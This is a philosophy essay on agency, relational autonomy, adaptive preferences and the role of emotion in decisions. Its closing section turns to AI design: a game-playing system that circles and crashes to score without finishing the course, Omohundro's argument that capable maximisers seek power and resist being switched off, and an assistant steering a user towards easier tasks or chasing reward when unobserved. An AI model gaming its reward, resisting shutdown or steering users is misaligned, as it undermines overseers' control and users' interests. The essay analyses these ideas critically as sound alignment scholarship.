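The disagreement is also partly about what "agency" means. Archer means conscious choice, while Burkitt means people having effects on the world and on each other, whether or not they have thought about it. On Burkitt's definition, agency obviously involves other people most of the time, but this does not answer whether choosing involves them.

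Archer's best reply is that reflection needs some distance between a person and what she is reflecting on. Ana can ask whether her family expects too much of her only if she can distinguish herself from those expectations. A constraint also needs someone to constrain, so if Ana were nothing more than her relationships, it would make no sense to say that one of them was holding her back. Archer adds that people sometimes change the roles they occupy. A nurse whose job consisted of following doctors' orders may make questioning them part of the job, and to do that she must bring something to the role that she didn't get from it.

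Archer's argument is persuasive against anyone who reduces people to their relationships, which Burkitt says he doesn't do. But Ana can get the necessary distance from one relationship through another. What she brings to her role as a nurse may come from her father, who challenged every bad argument at dinner. So Archer has shown that a person must be distinct from any given role, but she needs a further argument to show that part of the person comes from outside society. Her point about infants may be that argument, but it concerns how reflection begins, and Burkitt can answer that somebody looks after infants from the first day.

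### Adaptive preferences

People form adaptive preferences by unconsciously adjusting what they want to what they can get. Jon Elster explained this with the fable of a fox that can't reach some grapes and decides he doesn't want them. Other writers include preferences that come from lifelong habit. Martha Nussbaum describes women in India who stayed with husbands who beat them. One, Vasanti, thought the abuse was painful and bad, but also something that women have to put up with.

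A utility function that summarised Vasanti's choices would show only that she preferred staying to leaving. Similarly, the two nurses' choices to stay at home would look the same in a utility function, even though their reasons differed.

Not everyone who accepts a restrictive custom has adapted in this way. Uma Narayan describes the Sufi Pirzadi, a community in India whose women live in relative seclusion and veil in public. The women know that seclusion limits their education and movement. They also value the standing it gives them, and some depend on income from a shrine whose appeal to visitors rests on their visible purity. They understand the bargain they are making, so an outsider would be wrong to see them as dupes.

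Adaptive preferences create a dilemma for theories of autonomy. Under a neutral theory, autonomy depends only on how a person reflects, so Vasanti tends to count as autonomous if she has thought about her marriage and decided to stay. Marilyn Friedman accepts this conclusion for a woman who stays because of religious norms she cares about, though Friedman considers her less autonomous than a woman who rejects such norms.

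Christman's own theory is neutral too. He thinks a desire is a person's own if she wouldn't feel alienated from it after reflecting on how she came to have it. Because this test depends on her history, Christman isn't fully an atomist either. Benson objected to an earlier version of the test by describing a successful eighteen-year-old student who feels bad about herself because she doesn't have "the right look", and spends a great deal of time and money trying to acquire it. She learned to tie her worth to her appearance so early that she could review the whole process without objecting to any of it. People whom society has shaped more thoroughly will therefore pass the test more easily.

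A theorist can avoid this result by building values into autonomy. On some accounts, a preference for subservience is never autonomous. On Oshana's, a woman isn't autonomous if she lacks real power over her life, whatever she prefers. Christman (2004), in *Relational Autonomy, Liberal Individualism, and the Social Constitution of Selves*, objected that Oshana had in effect built an egalitarian ideal into the definition, so that no other political arrangement could be compatible with autonomy. The review of his later book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives the example of a military code of honour that demands unconditional obedience. An officer might affirm the code wholeheartedly after long reflection, and a theorist of this kind would still have to say that he doesn't govern himself, because the theorist doesn't approve of the way he does it.

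Khader thinks the consequences are worse for oppressed people than for officers. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People are entitled to make decisions about their own lives because they are autonomous.
2. If autonomy partly consists in decent social conditions, then oppressed people are less autonomous than their oppressors by definition.
3. So oppressed people have less of a claim to run their own lives than their oppressors have.

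She illustrates the danger with Lydia, a lawyer and a woman of colour. Lydia straightens her hair, dresses expensively and avoids seeming aggressive, because colleagues and clients then think her more competent and she gets better cases. Over the years she has come to enjoy doing this. If reformers ended these practices, women might have more options in the long run, but Lydia would lose something she cares about and her career depends on. A theorist who counts options as part of autonomy could report that Lydia had become more autonomous.

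Defenders of value-laden accounts have several replies. Oshana says that oppressive conditions take away people's autonomy, and that describing this in a theory does not. She also accepts that strong paternalism is sometimes justified to protect a person's autonomy. Stoljar says that women need the freedom to depart from oppressive norms, and that offering this freedom doesn't mean forcing them to use it. Mackenzie divides autonomy into a person's opportunities, her skills in governing herself, and her sense of being entitled to decide. Reformers can therefore supply missing opportunities without doubting her judgement.

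Khader replies to Stoljar that some opportunities are hard to provide without coercion. Clare Chambers, for example, has argued for a ban on breast implants, and on her reasoning a ban may be the best way to give women the opportunity to live without being expected to have large breasts. Mackenzie would have to explain why a woman's own judgement should outweigh new opportunities when the two conflict. Khader suspects that any good explanation would make self-governance the core of autonomy. Humphries (2025) has since taken Oshana's side in *Defending Relational Autonomy*.

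The third step of Khader's argument depends on using "autonomous" in the same sense throughout. A man in an unjust prison has almost no power over his life, but it doesn't follow that somebody else should make his decisions. The remedy is to release him. His right to decide rests on his competence, which he may still have. Oshana can therefore escape the paternalist conclusion, but only by admitting that what protects people from interference is closer to what the neutral theories describe. It seems better to say that Vasanti was competent to decide about her marriage, that her options were terrible, and that she might have wanted something else if they had been better. We don't need to combine these claims into a single verdict on her autonomy.

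Westlund offers a partial solution. She distinguishes someone who has never faced a challenge to her values from someone who could not take a challenge seriously, and regards only the second as lacking autonomy. Talking to Vasanti could help us learn which she was, and would at least be respectful. Benson (2011), in *Narrative Self-Understanding and Relational Autonomy*, doubts that this approach is as neutral as Westlund hopes, since people disagree about when they owe each other an answer. Stoljar argues in *Answerability* that being answerable may be enough for moral responsibility but isn't enough for autonomy. For example, the student who worries about her looks might defend her standards of beauty fluently and still lack autonomy.

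### The dissenter, and Ana

The causal claim, that a community makes its members into agents, allows that a member could turn against the community. For example, parents who teach a child to argue give her a skill she can use against them.

Oshana's account has more trouble with a woman who defies a regime that punishes every show of independence. On this account she has very little autonomy, although many people would consider her a model of it. Meyers points to "firebrand, adventure-loving resisters" who flourish when they have something to oppose. Oshana can correctly reply that the dissenter is fighting for a power she doesn't yet have, but then the dissenter's ability to fight must come from something other than that power.

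Burkitt's theory handles the case better, because each person has many relationships, at different times and places. A girl may learn at home that daughters obey and at school that rules need reasons. When she refuses to marry the man her family has chosen, she is relying on her teacher, or on a cousin who got away. Benson observes that members of marginal groups often have to develop new standards together before they can reject the old ones, as women did in consciousness-raising groups.

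So a dissenter can criticise any one of her relationships by drawing on the others, much as Ana can question her desires one at a time. But someone who gave up every desire would have no reason to do anything, whereas a hermit who has broken with everyone still chops wood and plans for the winter. He may owe his language and stubbornness to people he once knew, but he doesn't need them now to act. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that agency consists in present relationships.

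Burkitt also does not explain why the girl's sister, who had the same teacher and the same cousin, went through with her own marriage. If he looked for finer differences between the sisters' relationships, he would no doubt find some. Archer would say that the sisters had thought about it and come to different conclusions.

Ana's wish to stay may be an adaptive preference. Perhaps her relatives have always assumed that a daughter will look after her father, and would never have asked it of a son. We couldn't tell from her choices alone. We would have to ask whether she has ever seriously imagined someone else looking after him, whether her family would still welcome her if she left, and what she would say to a friend who thought she was wasting her life.

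She may have excellent answers. If so, neither her upbringing nor her relatives' expectations give anyone else a right to overrule her, and she can take or refuse the post on her own authority. But if she once promised her father that she would stay, only he can release her from that promise, however long she examines her motives.

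## Are emotions part of good deliberation?

Ana can't examine her motives for staying without feeling something about them. She dreads leaving her father, sometimes resents him for being ill, and is ashamed of the resentment. People often advise each other to let such feelings settle before deciding anything. Philosophers who defend emotional accounts of agency think Ana would lose something useful by following this advice, but they don't all mean the same thing. They make three claims:

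- Emotions motivate. Ana's fear for her father gets her onto the bus to see him.
- Emotions direct attention. Because she is afraid, she notices that he now grips the banister with both hands.
- Emotions perceive reasons. Her fear is a way of seeing that he is in danger, and it may be right when her considered judgement is wrong.

Almost everyone accepts that emotions motivate people. Humeans can count an emotion as a desire or the cause of one, and defenders of the detached deliberator think Ana can step back from her fear as she can from any other motive. The claims about attention and perception are a bigger problem for them, because if Ana steps back from her fear, she may stop noticing what it helped her see.

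### Emotions and attention

In *The Rationality of Emotion* (1987), the philosopher Ronald de Sousa took up what AI researchers call the frame problem. Daniel Dennett had illustrated it with a story about a robot whose spare battery is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. The robot pulls the wagon out to get the battery. It knows that the bomb is also on the wagon, but it hasn't worked out that pulling the wagon will bring the bomb too. The designers then build a robot that checks the consequences of its actions. The bomb explodes just after this robot has proved that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. A third robot can tell relevant consequences from irrelevant ones, but it is still listing the thousands it should ignore when its bomb goes off.

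People face the same problem. Ana could think about the shape of the electric sockets abroad or how many of her future colleagues are left-handed, and logic alone gives her no reason to ignore these. She never considers them because she is worried about her father and excited about the work. De Sousa argued that emotions temporarily limit which facts a person takes in, which questions she asks and which conclusions she draws. Ward (2019), in *Moving Stories*, also treats emotions as directing the mind towards particular aspects of a situation.

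This explains how deliberation can start, but doesn't show that it starts from the right considerations. De Sousa's own example was Iago, who makes Othello jealous largely by getting him to notice certain things and letting him draw his own conclusions.

### Can an emotion be right?

Christine Tappolet holds that emotions are perceptions of value. On her view, a person who fears a dog perceives it as dangerous, much as they perceive a tomato as red, and need not also judge that it is dangerous. A passenger may be terrified of a flight they firmly judge to be safe, just as two lines in an optical illusion still look unequal to someone who has measured them.

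Bennett Helm objected that this comparison makes the passenger too rational. Nobody is irrational for seeing the lines as unequal, but it does seem irrational to fear what one judges to be safe. On Helm's account, feeling an emotion commits someone to the importance of something, so emotions come in patterns. If Ana is afraid for her father, she ought to be relieved when his test results are good and angry with a carer who neglects him. If she felt neither, we would doubt that she had been afraid *for him*. Helm thinks that such patterns are part of what makes her father matter to her, and that she can use them to criticise a single emotion that fits badly with the rest.

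Michael Brady raised a different difficulty. If someone asks why you think there is a dog in the garden, "I can see it" is a good answer. But "I'm afraid of it" isn't a good answer to why you think the dog is dangerous, because they will want to know what is frightening about it. Brady concluded that fear is useful mainly because it keeps your attention on the dog while you look for reasons, which can then replace the fear.

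If he is right, the claim about perception largely reduces to the claim about attention. That is plausible for fears that people have time to check. But suppose a nurse with twenty years' experience often feels that a patient is about to get worse and is usually right, though she can never identify the sign that alarmed her. She has no better reason to replace her feeling with, and she would be foolish to ignore it.

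### Huckleberry Finn's judgement

In Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, Huck, a white boy, travels down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Huck has grown up believing that helping a slave escape is theft, and his conscience torments him about Jim's owner, Miss Watson, who never did him any harm. He decides to turn Jim in and paddles off to do it. Two men hunting runaways ask him whether the man on his raft is black or white. Huck tries to tell them the truth but can't. He says the man is white, and afterwards blames his own weakness.

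Jonathan Bennett discussed this episode in 1974 as a conflict between sympathy and a bad morality. In *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), Nomy Arpaly argued that Huck is moved by more than sympathy. A merely squeamish boy might have told the same lie, but Huck has spent a long time talking with Jim about his hopes and fears, and has come to see him as a person like himself, though he never puts this into words. Arpaly thinks this recognition stops Huck from betraying Jim. Since the fact that Jim is a person is also the reason Huck shouldn't betray him, Huck acts for the right reason while believing that he is doing wrong.

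It is hard to accept that Huck ought to have overcome his reluctance to turn Jim in, or that he would have done better with a stronger will, yet both follow if considered judgement always has authority over feeling. A defender of reflection can reply that Huck reflected badly, because he never questioned what adults had taught him about property, and that better reflection would have led him to protect Jim. No doubt it would have, but Huck had to decide at once, with the ideas he had, and his feeling for Jim was the main thing that counted against those ideas. If he had set that feeling aside to think clearly, he would have had little left to correct himself with.

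This doesn't mean that feelings should have authority over judgment instead. A man might sincerely judge that people of all races are equals but feel uneasy when a black passenger sits next to him. Like Huck, he has a conviction that conflicts with a feeling, but this man should trust his conviction. Neither of them can tell which to trust from the conflict alone.

Karen Jones distinguishes tracking reasons from responding to them *as* reasons. An animal that runs from a predator tracks a reason without having the concept of a reason, and human emotions often work the same way. But people can also monitor themselves and learn when their feelings and judgements tend to go wrong. Her work suggests that detached reflection deserves authority where it has proved reliable. That seems right, though Huck was too young to have learned much about his own reliability.

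### Elliot and the somatic marker hypothesis

The neurologist Antonio Damasio studied patients who seemed to have lost the feelings that might have corrected their judgement. The best known is Elliot, whom scientific papers call EVR. Because of a brain tumour, he lost much of his ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the part of the frontal lobes above the eye sockets. Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence (2006) report in *The somatic marker hypothesis* that he then became unable to make decisions, especially about his personal life, and tended to choose unsuitable friends and business partners. Yet his reasoning, memory, attention and knowledge of social life were normal or better. In later tests, he and similar patients had difficulty expressing emotion and experiencing feelings.

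In *Descartes' Error* (1994), Damasio describes offering another such patient two dates for his next appointment. The man took out his diary and spent almost half an hour listing reasons for and against each, including his other engagements and the likely weather. When Damasio finally told him to come on the second date, the man said that was fine.

Damasio's explanation is the somatic marker hypothesis. When a person considers an option, her body reacts based on how similar choices turned out before, and her stomach may tighten, for example. The ventromedial cortex connects this reaction with the option, so she can drop the options that feel bad and think carefully only about the rest. Her brain can also simulate the reaction without waiting for her body, which Damasio calls the "as-if" loop. She need not be aware of any of this. Patients like Elliot can still weigh pros and cons, but without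 these reactions they have too many options to compare.

### The Iowa Gambling Task

Elliot's injury might have damaged something other than his emotions that people need for making decisions. Antoine Bechara, Damasio and others at the University of Iowa therefore devised a card game to test the hypothesis. Players receive a loan of $2,000 in play money and turn over 100 cards, one at a time, from any of four decks. Every card wins money, but some also carry a loss. *Is deck C an advantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?* lists the payoffs card by card, and over ten cards they come to this:

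| Deck | Win on each card | Losses in ten cards | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, from $150 to $350 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | One of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | Five, of about $50 each | +$250 |
| D | $50 | One of $250 | +$250 |

Players don't know the payoffs or when the game will end. They have to discover that the two decks with the bigger wins lose money overall.

In 1994, the Iowa group compared six patients who had ventromedial damage with 44 healthy people. The healthy players gradually moved to the good decks, while the patients kept preferring the bad ones. In 1996, the group tested seven patients and 12 healthy people and also measured skin conductance, which rises when a person sweats slightly from arousal. Patients and healthy players both reacted after they won or lost. After a while, the healthy players also began to react just before choosing a card, and more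 strongly if the deck was bad. The patients never developed this earlier reaction.

In 1997, the group stopped the game every ten cards to ask ten healthy players and six patients what they thought was going on. The healthy players apparently began to react to the bad decks and avoid them before they could report even a hunch. About 30 per cent of the healthy players never worked out the game but still played well, while half of the patients worked it out but kept choosing badly. The group concluded that knowing which decks are good is neither necessary nor sufficient for choosing well.

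### What the players knew

Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that the healthy players had known more than they said. The Iowa group had asked only broad questions, such as what players knew about the game and how they felt about it. Maia and McClelland put those questions to 20 students and gave another 20 a detailed questionnaire, first after 20 cards and then after every ten. The second group rated each deck, estimated its average result, and named the deck they would choose if they could draw from only one.

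At every stage, most of them correctly identified one of the two decks that had done best for them so far, and their answers were better than their choices. Apart from one student who seemed to play at random, only one chose well after the early cards without giving accurate numbers. Her comments showed that she understood what was wrong with the bad decks. The two groups of students played about equally well, so the detailed questions probably hadn't taught anyone the game.

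If players know which decks are bad, that knowledge might be causing them to sweat. Maia and McClelland claimed to have shown that unconscious influences aren't needed to explain how people play, but not to have ruled them out. They also pointed out that the Iowa group's evidence that players chose well before having any hunch had not been statistically significant.

The 2014 review *Emotion-based learning* objects that their questions missed what players felt about the decks. This is a fair point, since a player who rates a deck as bad may be reporting a feeling rather than a calculation. But the original result was striking because it pointed to an unconscious guide, and a feeling that a player can report is not unconscious.

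In *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* (2005), Bechara, Damasio and colleagues replied that their theory had never required emotional signals to be unconscious. Their main point was that these signals help people act on what they know, which would explain why some patients knew which decks were bad and still chose from them.

Maia and McClelland suggested another explanation, that these patients may have had trouble abandoning a choice that used to pay. The bad decks look better at first because deck B's only loss comes near the end of its first ten cards. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah tested this explanation by rearranging the cards to remove the bad decks' early advantage, and patients with ventromedial damage then played about as well as healthy people. The Iowa group answered that people need an emotional signal to stop doing what used to work. They may be right,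 but if every failure to change course is attributed to a missing somatic marker, it is hard to see what evidence would count against the hypothesis.

### The evidence from the body

Dunn and colleagues reviewed the wider evidence and found several problems with the skin-conductance results. The bad decks in the original game have larger wins and losses as well as worse results overall. When Tomb and colleagues gave the larger sums to the good decks, players reacted more strongly before choosing from the good decks, but still chose them. Their sweating may therefore have reflected how much was at stake. In a study of 96 students by Crone and colleagues, only the best third of players reacted differently to good and bad decks, although the middle third also learned the game.

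Other researchers tested people whose brains receive less information from their bodies. Six patients with pure autonomic failure, a condition that removes many of the body's automatic responses, played better than healthy people. Patients with spinal cord injuries played no worse. Damasio's supporters can say that these patients still received other signals from the body, or that they relied on the as-if loop. Dunn and colleagues reply that no experiment could realistically block both the loop and every bodily signal, which makes the hypothesis very difficult to disprove.

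*Sweating the small stuff* (Simonovic, Stupple and colleagues, 2019), a later meta-analysis of results from healthy players only, found a little support for it. In 15 studies with 1,147 people, reactions before a choice were correlated with success at r = 0.22, which would account for about 5 per cent of the variation between players. In eight studies with 678 people, players reacted more strongly before choosing from bad decks than from good ones, but only slightly (r = 0.10). Two studies of only 12 players each found by far the largest differences, and the analysis suggested that studies with negative results had gone unpublished.

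Neither correlation shows that the reactions caused anyone to choose well. Fernie and Tunney (2013), in *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge*, found that players learned the game after they began to understand the decks, and without reacting differently to good and bad decks. *Testing the somatic marker hypothesis in decisions-from-experience with non-stationary outcome probabilities* used a choice task whose payoffs changed over time, and its skin-conductance results didn't support the hypothesis either.

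Linquist and Bartol, in *Two Myths About Somatic Markers*, distinguish Damasio's hypothesis about how emotions guide decisions from the evidence that emotions play an important part at all. There is only weak evidence that people choose by means of bodily signals, but much better evidence that patients like Elliot make terrible decisions despite normal intelligence. Their loss of emotion remains a plausible cause but not a proven one, because Dunn and colleagues also describe a patient with damage in the same region who played badly although his emotional responses were largely intact.

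Even if Damasio were entirely right, the card game would be odd evidence against rational choice theory. A good choice in the game is one that wins more money on average, so the most the game could show is that emotions help people maximise their expected winnings.

### Feelings that mislead

The Iowa researchers also found evidence that emotions can lead to worse decisions. In a 2005 study by Baba Shiv and others, including Bechara and Damasio, players decided in each of 20 rounds whether to keep a dollar or bet it on a coin toss that paid either $2.50 or nothing. The bet was worth $1.25 on average, so a player who wanted the most money should always have taken it. Patients with damage to brain areas involved in emotion bet in about 84 per cent of rounds, and healthy players in about 58 per cent. The healthy players became cautious after losing a toss, although the next toss was just as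 favourable, and they finished with less money than the patients.

Psychologists call a feeling integral if it is about the decision itself and incidental if it carries over from something else. Simonovic and colleagues describe experiments in which students played a version of the card game while holding emotionally charged words in memory. Pleasant words improved their choices and unpleasant words worsened them, though the words were unrelated to the cards.

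In a 1983 study, Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore telephoned people and asked how satisfied they were with their lives. People gave higher ratings on sunny days than on rainy ones, but not if the interviewer had first mentioned the weather. The weather effect may not be real, since Richard Lucas and Nicole Lawless found no reliable sign of it in 2013 among more than a million Americans. Schwarz and Clore's explanation is still sensible. People often treat a mood as information about whatever they are thinking about, and they can stop once they realise where the mood came from.

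Incidental feelings give bad evidence about a decision, but integral feelings may too. The cautious players' fear was about the bet they were considering, and the uneasy man on the bus is reacting to the passenger beside him, so both feelings are integral. To find out whether such a feeling is reliable, a person has to look at what prompts it.

### Can a decision theorist use Ana's dread?

One Sunday, Ana comes home from her father's with a feeling of dread. He was cheerful, he ate well, and his last blood test was fine. A decision theorist could treat the dread as evidence. Suppose Ana had thought there was a 30 per cent chance that his health was declining. She knows that she comes home with this feeling after 80 per cent of visits when he is declining, and after 20 per cent when he isn't. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that he is declining is now:

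(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 0.63

She should roughly double her estimate, even if she never works out what she noticed. So rational choice theory is compatible with the claim that people sometimes detect facts through emotion that they miss in explicit judgement.

Rational-choice theory can also accept much of what de Sousa says about attention. Thinking takes time, so an agent who examined every option would do worse than one with a good shortcut, and fear may be such a shortcut. But the theorist can't have Ana calculate which considerations are worth her attention, because she would have to think about each one first. The theorist has to assume that she already has a list of options and outcomes, and if de Sousa is right, her emotions drew up much of it. In that case the theory still works well, but it leaves out part of how she deliberates.

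The same theorist can account for the way feelings depend on a person's past. David Velleman, whom Ward discusses, observed that a student who abandons a doctorate halfway gets no emotional resolution from it, not even disappointment. Adding up only future benefits would often favor abandoning a failing project, but many people carry on because they want that part of their lives to make sense. The theorist can represent this by assigning utilities to whole histories. Ana may then rank seeing her father through his illness above leaving in the middle of it, partly because of the two years she has already given him.

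The claim that emotions perceive *value* is harder for a rational-choice theorist to accommodate. Suppose Ana's dread is about what she would be doing to her father by leaving, not about his health. No probability has changed, but the theorist could say she has learned something about her own utility function, namely that staying was always worth more to her than she thought. On Helm's view, though, there may have been no such fact for her to learn, because her dread and the feelings connected with it help to make staying matter to her. If Tappolet is right, the dread can also be correct or mistaken about how bad it would be to leave. A theory that takes Ana's preferences as given cannot represent such a mistake.

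Hardt's *Moral Agency* (2017) also questions the idea that emotions only supply material for a separate process of reasoning. Jesse Prinz had argued that deliberation triggers the emotions that make up a moral judgement but doesn't include them. Hardt argues that emotions and reasoning work together, so feelings are part of moral deliberation. If so, being ashamed, hopeful or fond of her father is part of how Ana decides what her dread means. This fits Burkitt's view that people's feelings about each other shape how they reflect.

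Ana can still check her dread. If she quarrelled with her manager that morning, or slept badly after a run of night shifts, she should wait a day and see whether the dread is still there. If it is, she can ask what sets it off. Suppose a neighbour offers to fit a second banister and look in on her father every morning. If Ana has been afraid for him, the offer should ease her dread somewhat. If it doesn't, she may be afraid of something else, such as what her aunts will say, or living alone in a country where she knows nobody.

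## How do AI designers use the rational-choice model, and what do its critics object to?

Suppose Ana tells an AI assistant about the post, her father and her dread, and asks it what she should do. The engineers who built the assistant may have used the rational-choice model in any of three ways:

- As a standard for the machine. They trained the assistant to earn as high a numerical score as possible.
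- As a model of people. They worked out what to score by assuming that people mostly choose what they prefer.
- As a prediction. They expect any sufficiently capable system to end up behaving like a consistent maximiser, however they build it.

An engineer can accept one of these and reject the others. For example, they can train a delivery robot with numerical rewards without believing that nurses work that way or that the robot's successors will.

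### A standard for machines

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (1995) presents AI as the project of building rational agents. Roughly, a rational agent picks the action it can expect to do best by a performance measure, given what it has perceived and already knows. The designer chooses the measure. In *Paradigms of Computational Agency*, Srinivasa and Deshmukh (2021) count rational choice as one of four traditions in the design of software agents. They also repeat an old slogan about how agents differ from objects, the ordinary components of a program. It says "Objects do it for free, agents do it for money," where "money" here means utility.

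In reinforcement learning, the performance measure is a reward, which is a number that the system receives after each action. The system's task is to maximise the total it can expect over time:

E[R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₜ]

Suppose a hospital robot earns 10 points for delivering medicine and loses 1 point for every minute it takes. The lift takes three minutes, but one time in five it is out of order and the trip takes ten minutes longer. The expected total is 10 − 3 − (0.2 × 10) = 5. The ramp always takes four minutes, so its total is 6, and the robot should use the ramp. Instead of calculating these totals, a learning algorithm can have the robot try both routes many times and make it more likely to repeat whichever earned more points.

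The rational-choice standard is only as good as the performance measure it uses. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) mentions a system that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. It never finished the course, because it had found a bug that let it get a high score by going in circles and crashing.

A more technical limit is that rewards usually depend only on the current situation and the action. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* gives promises as an example of what such rewards can't easily express. Suppose the robot told Ana's father that it would be back at four. His room looks the same at four whether or not it made the promise, so a reward based on the room can't favour keeping it. The designers can fix this by adding the promise to the robot's description of its situation, but they have to realise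 beforehand that promises matter.

Designers can do all of this without taking a view about what people are like. Human agents are social and emotional, but a critic who points this out has not yet raised an objection to the designers' robot.

### A prediction about capable machines

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2007 and 2008 that advanced AI systems would become rational agents whether or not anyone designed them that way. Together with a later addition about power, the argument runs roughly as follows:

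1. A system with inconsistent preferences will sometimes waste resources that it could have kept, as the stamp collector did.
2. A system that can understand and rewrite itself will notice the waste and remove the inconsistency.
3. So capable systems will come to behave as if they were maximising expected utility.
4. For many utility functions, a maximiser does better if it has more power over its surroundings and nobody can switch it off.

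This argument strongly influenced AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act reliably on human values. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, researchers traditionally took the third step for granted and saw their problem as making a utility maximiser safe.

The first step fails for some kinds of inconsistency. As we saw with Ana's career and her father, an agent with gaps in its preferences can avoid paying for what it could have had for free.

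Adam Bales has questioned the second step, because becoming perfectly consistent has drawbacks and may bring little benefit. Some of the drawbacks are computational. A nurse with 20 home visits to make can order them in about 2.4 quintillion ways. A system that had to find the best order, and keep all its other choices consistent with it, might never act. Modibo Camara proved that for a large class of utility functions no agent can do the necessary calculations in a reasonable time, so it has to approximate. But a system that pursued power by approximate methods could still do a great deal of harm, just as the nurse can find a decent route in a minute by always going to the nearest patient next.

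Rohin Shah, Richard Ngo and Bales also point out that the third step predicts very little by itself because, as with Ana's choices, any behaviour, even doing nothing, fits some utility function. To reach the fourth step, a theorist must assume something about which utility functions real systems will have. For example, a system whose utility function covers only its next answer would gain nothing from having power next year.

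But designers may want an assistant that works across many tasks, which brings the problem back. Suppose the assistant's reward depends on the task Ana sets, and it maximises the total over all tasks. It would then gain by steering her away from questions about her father and towards recipes, which are easier to get right. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* suggests a remedy adapted from Elliott Thornley's work on systems that don't resist being switched off. Such an assistant would rank the ways of doing any given task but have no preference between different sequences of tasks. It could then work hard on whatever Ana asked without having a reason to steer her choice. According to the paper, nobody yet knows how to build this at scale.

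So the arguments from consistency don't show that every capable system must become a maximiser. They still give good reason to worry about a system that its designers have pushed to maximise something over a long period, because those designers have supplied the assumption the arguments were missing.

### How preference learning works

Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer to Ana's question. Designers therefore ask people to compare answers, and fit a score to their choices. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback:

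1. A language model writes two answers to the same question.
2. A person, called a rater, picks the better one.
3. After collecting many such choices, engineers fit a reward model to them. This is usually another neural network, which gives each answer a number, and they adjust it until the answers people picked tend to get the higher numbers.
4. They train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from how it wrote before.

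Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the separate reward model and adjust the language model directly to fit the choices.

The third step needs a theory of how a person's choices depend on how good the answers are. Most engineers use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the probability that a rater picks A is:

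P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

It follows that the odds of picking A depend only on the gap between the scores:

r(A) − r(B) = ln(P(A over B) / P(B over A))

Suppose answer A advises Ana to talk to her father before she decides, and answer B compares the two salaries. If 60 per cent of raters pick A, the odds are 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5, and the fitted gap is ln(1.5), or about 0.41.

The gap of 0.41 describes how the raters divided as a group, and there may be no individual rater with a mild preference for A. Perhaps 60 of 100 raters would pick A every time because they think family comes first, and the other 40 would pick B every time because they think Ana asked about a job. Fitting the model to any one of these raters would give an infinite gap in favor of A or B. The group's gap would also be 0.41 if all 100 raters were undecided and each leaned slightly towards A.

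A group can also lack a consistent ranking even when each of its members has one. For example, one rater might rank three answers A, B, C, a second B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. Two of the three then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The scores that best fit these rankings are all equal, as if the raters were indifferent, although none of them is. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* cites a proof that fitting one reward model to many people amounts to a voting rule called the Borda count, which gives each answer points according to its place in each voter's ranking. The Borda count may be a reasonable way to run an election, but its result doesn't show what any particular person prefers.

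The size of the gap also depends on how reliable we take the raters to be. The Bradley-Terry formula is a special case of what AI researchers call Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(β × its expected utility). When β is zero, people choose at random, and as β grows they come closer to always choosing the best option. Our 60 per cent gives a gap of 0.41 if β is 1, but about 0.20 if β is 2. The same choices could therefore come from reliable raters with a weak preference or from less reliable raters with a stronger one.

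This procedure does not turn the language model into a utility maximiser either. The reward model scores answers during training, and the training makes some kinds of answer more likely. After its release, the assistant can keep writing such answers without calculating any score. Similarly, a student nurse whose teachers praised her for tidy charts may keep tidy charts for the rest of her career without trying to maximise praise. But she might also have learned to chase praise. To find out, we would have to observe her when nobody was marking her work, just as we would have to observe the assistant when its answers were not being scored.

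### How common the model is

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers on aligning AI with human values, using the same list of questions for each. Of these papers, 79 per cent contained no definition or description of values. Some 82 per cent used preferences as a stand-in for values, and 87 per cent relied on utility maximisation, explicitly or otherwise. Only 3 per cent described values in what anthropologists call a "thick" way, which includes the social setting that gives an activity its meaning. In 91 per cent, the researchers didn't specify whose values they meant.

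These percentages don't describe AI research in general. Smart and colleagues drew their sample from later work, published between 2016 and 2024, that cites four well-known papers closely tied to preference learning, and such work will tend to use preferences. The study's readers also disagreed quite often about how to classify the papers. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they averaged 0.22 on whether a paper defined values, 0.37 on whether it used utility maximisation, and 0.47 on whether it relied on preferences or principles. Correcting for chance lowers scores sharply when most papers get the same answer, and uncorrected agreement on these questions was between 75 and 86 per cent. Still, the figure of 79 per cent is best read as "most".

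Smart and colleagues seem to go too far when they conclude that anyone who uses these methods is committed to a picture of human values as individual, unchanging and reducible to a single quantity. Some engineers explicitly claim less. The OpenAI researchers who popularised the method for language models wrote that it fitted their system to the stated preferences of "a specific group of people (mostly our labelers and researchers)", which they distinguished from human values more broadly. Designers can use a utility function as a tool without believing that it describes what people are, much as an architect can use the average height of adults. This becomes a mistake when they forget whose preferences they averaged.

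### Telling preferences from mistakes

Choices are evidence of what people want only if we know something about how they go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann split the explanation of a person's behaviour into two parts. One is a reward function R, which represents what she wants. The other is a planner p, which represents how she gets from what she wants to what she does, including all her biases and blunders. Together they have to produce her policy π, which is what she would do in every situation:

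p(R) = π

Suppose we know Ana's policy perfectly. She visits her father, checks his medicines and turns down the post. All of these explanations fit:

- She loves her father and chooses fairly sensibly.
- She would like to be rid of him, but always does the opposite of what would get her what she wants.
- She wants nothing at all, and this is simply how she behaves.
- At each moment she wants only to do exactly what she then does, and she always succeeds.

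More observation won't help, because each explanation already covers everything she would ever do.

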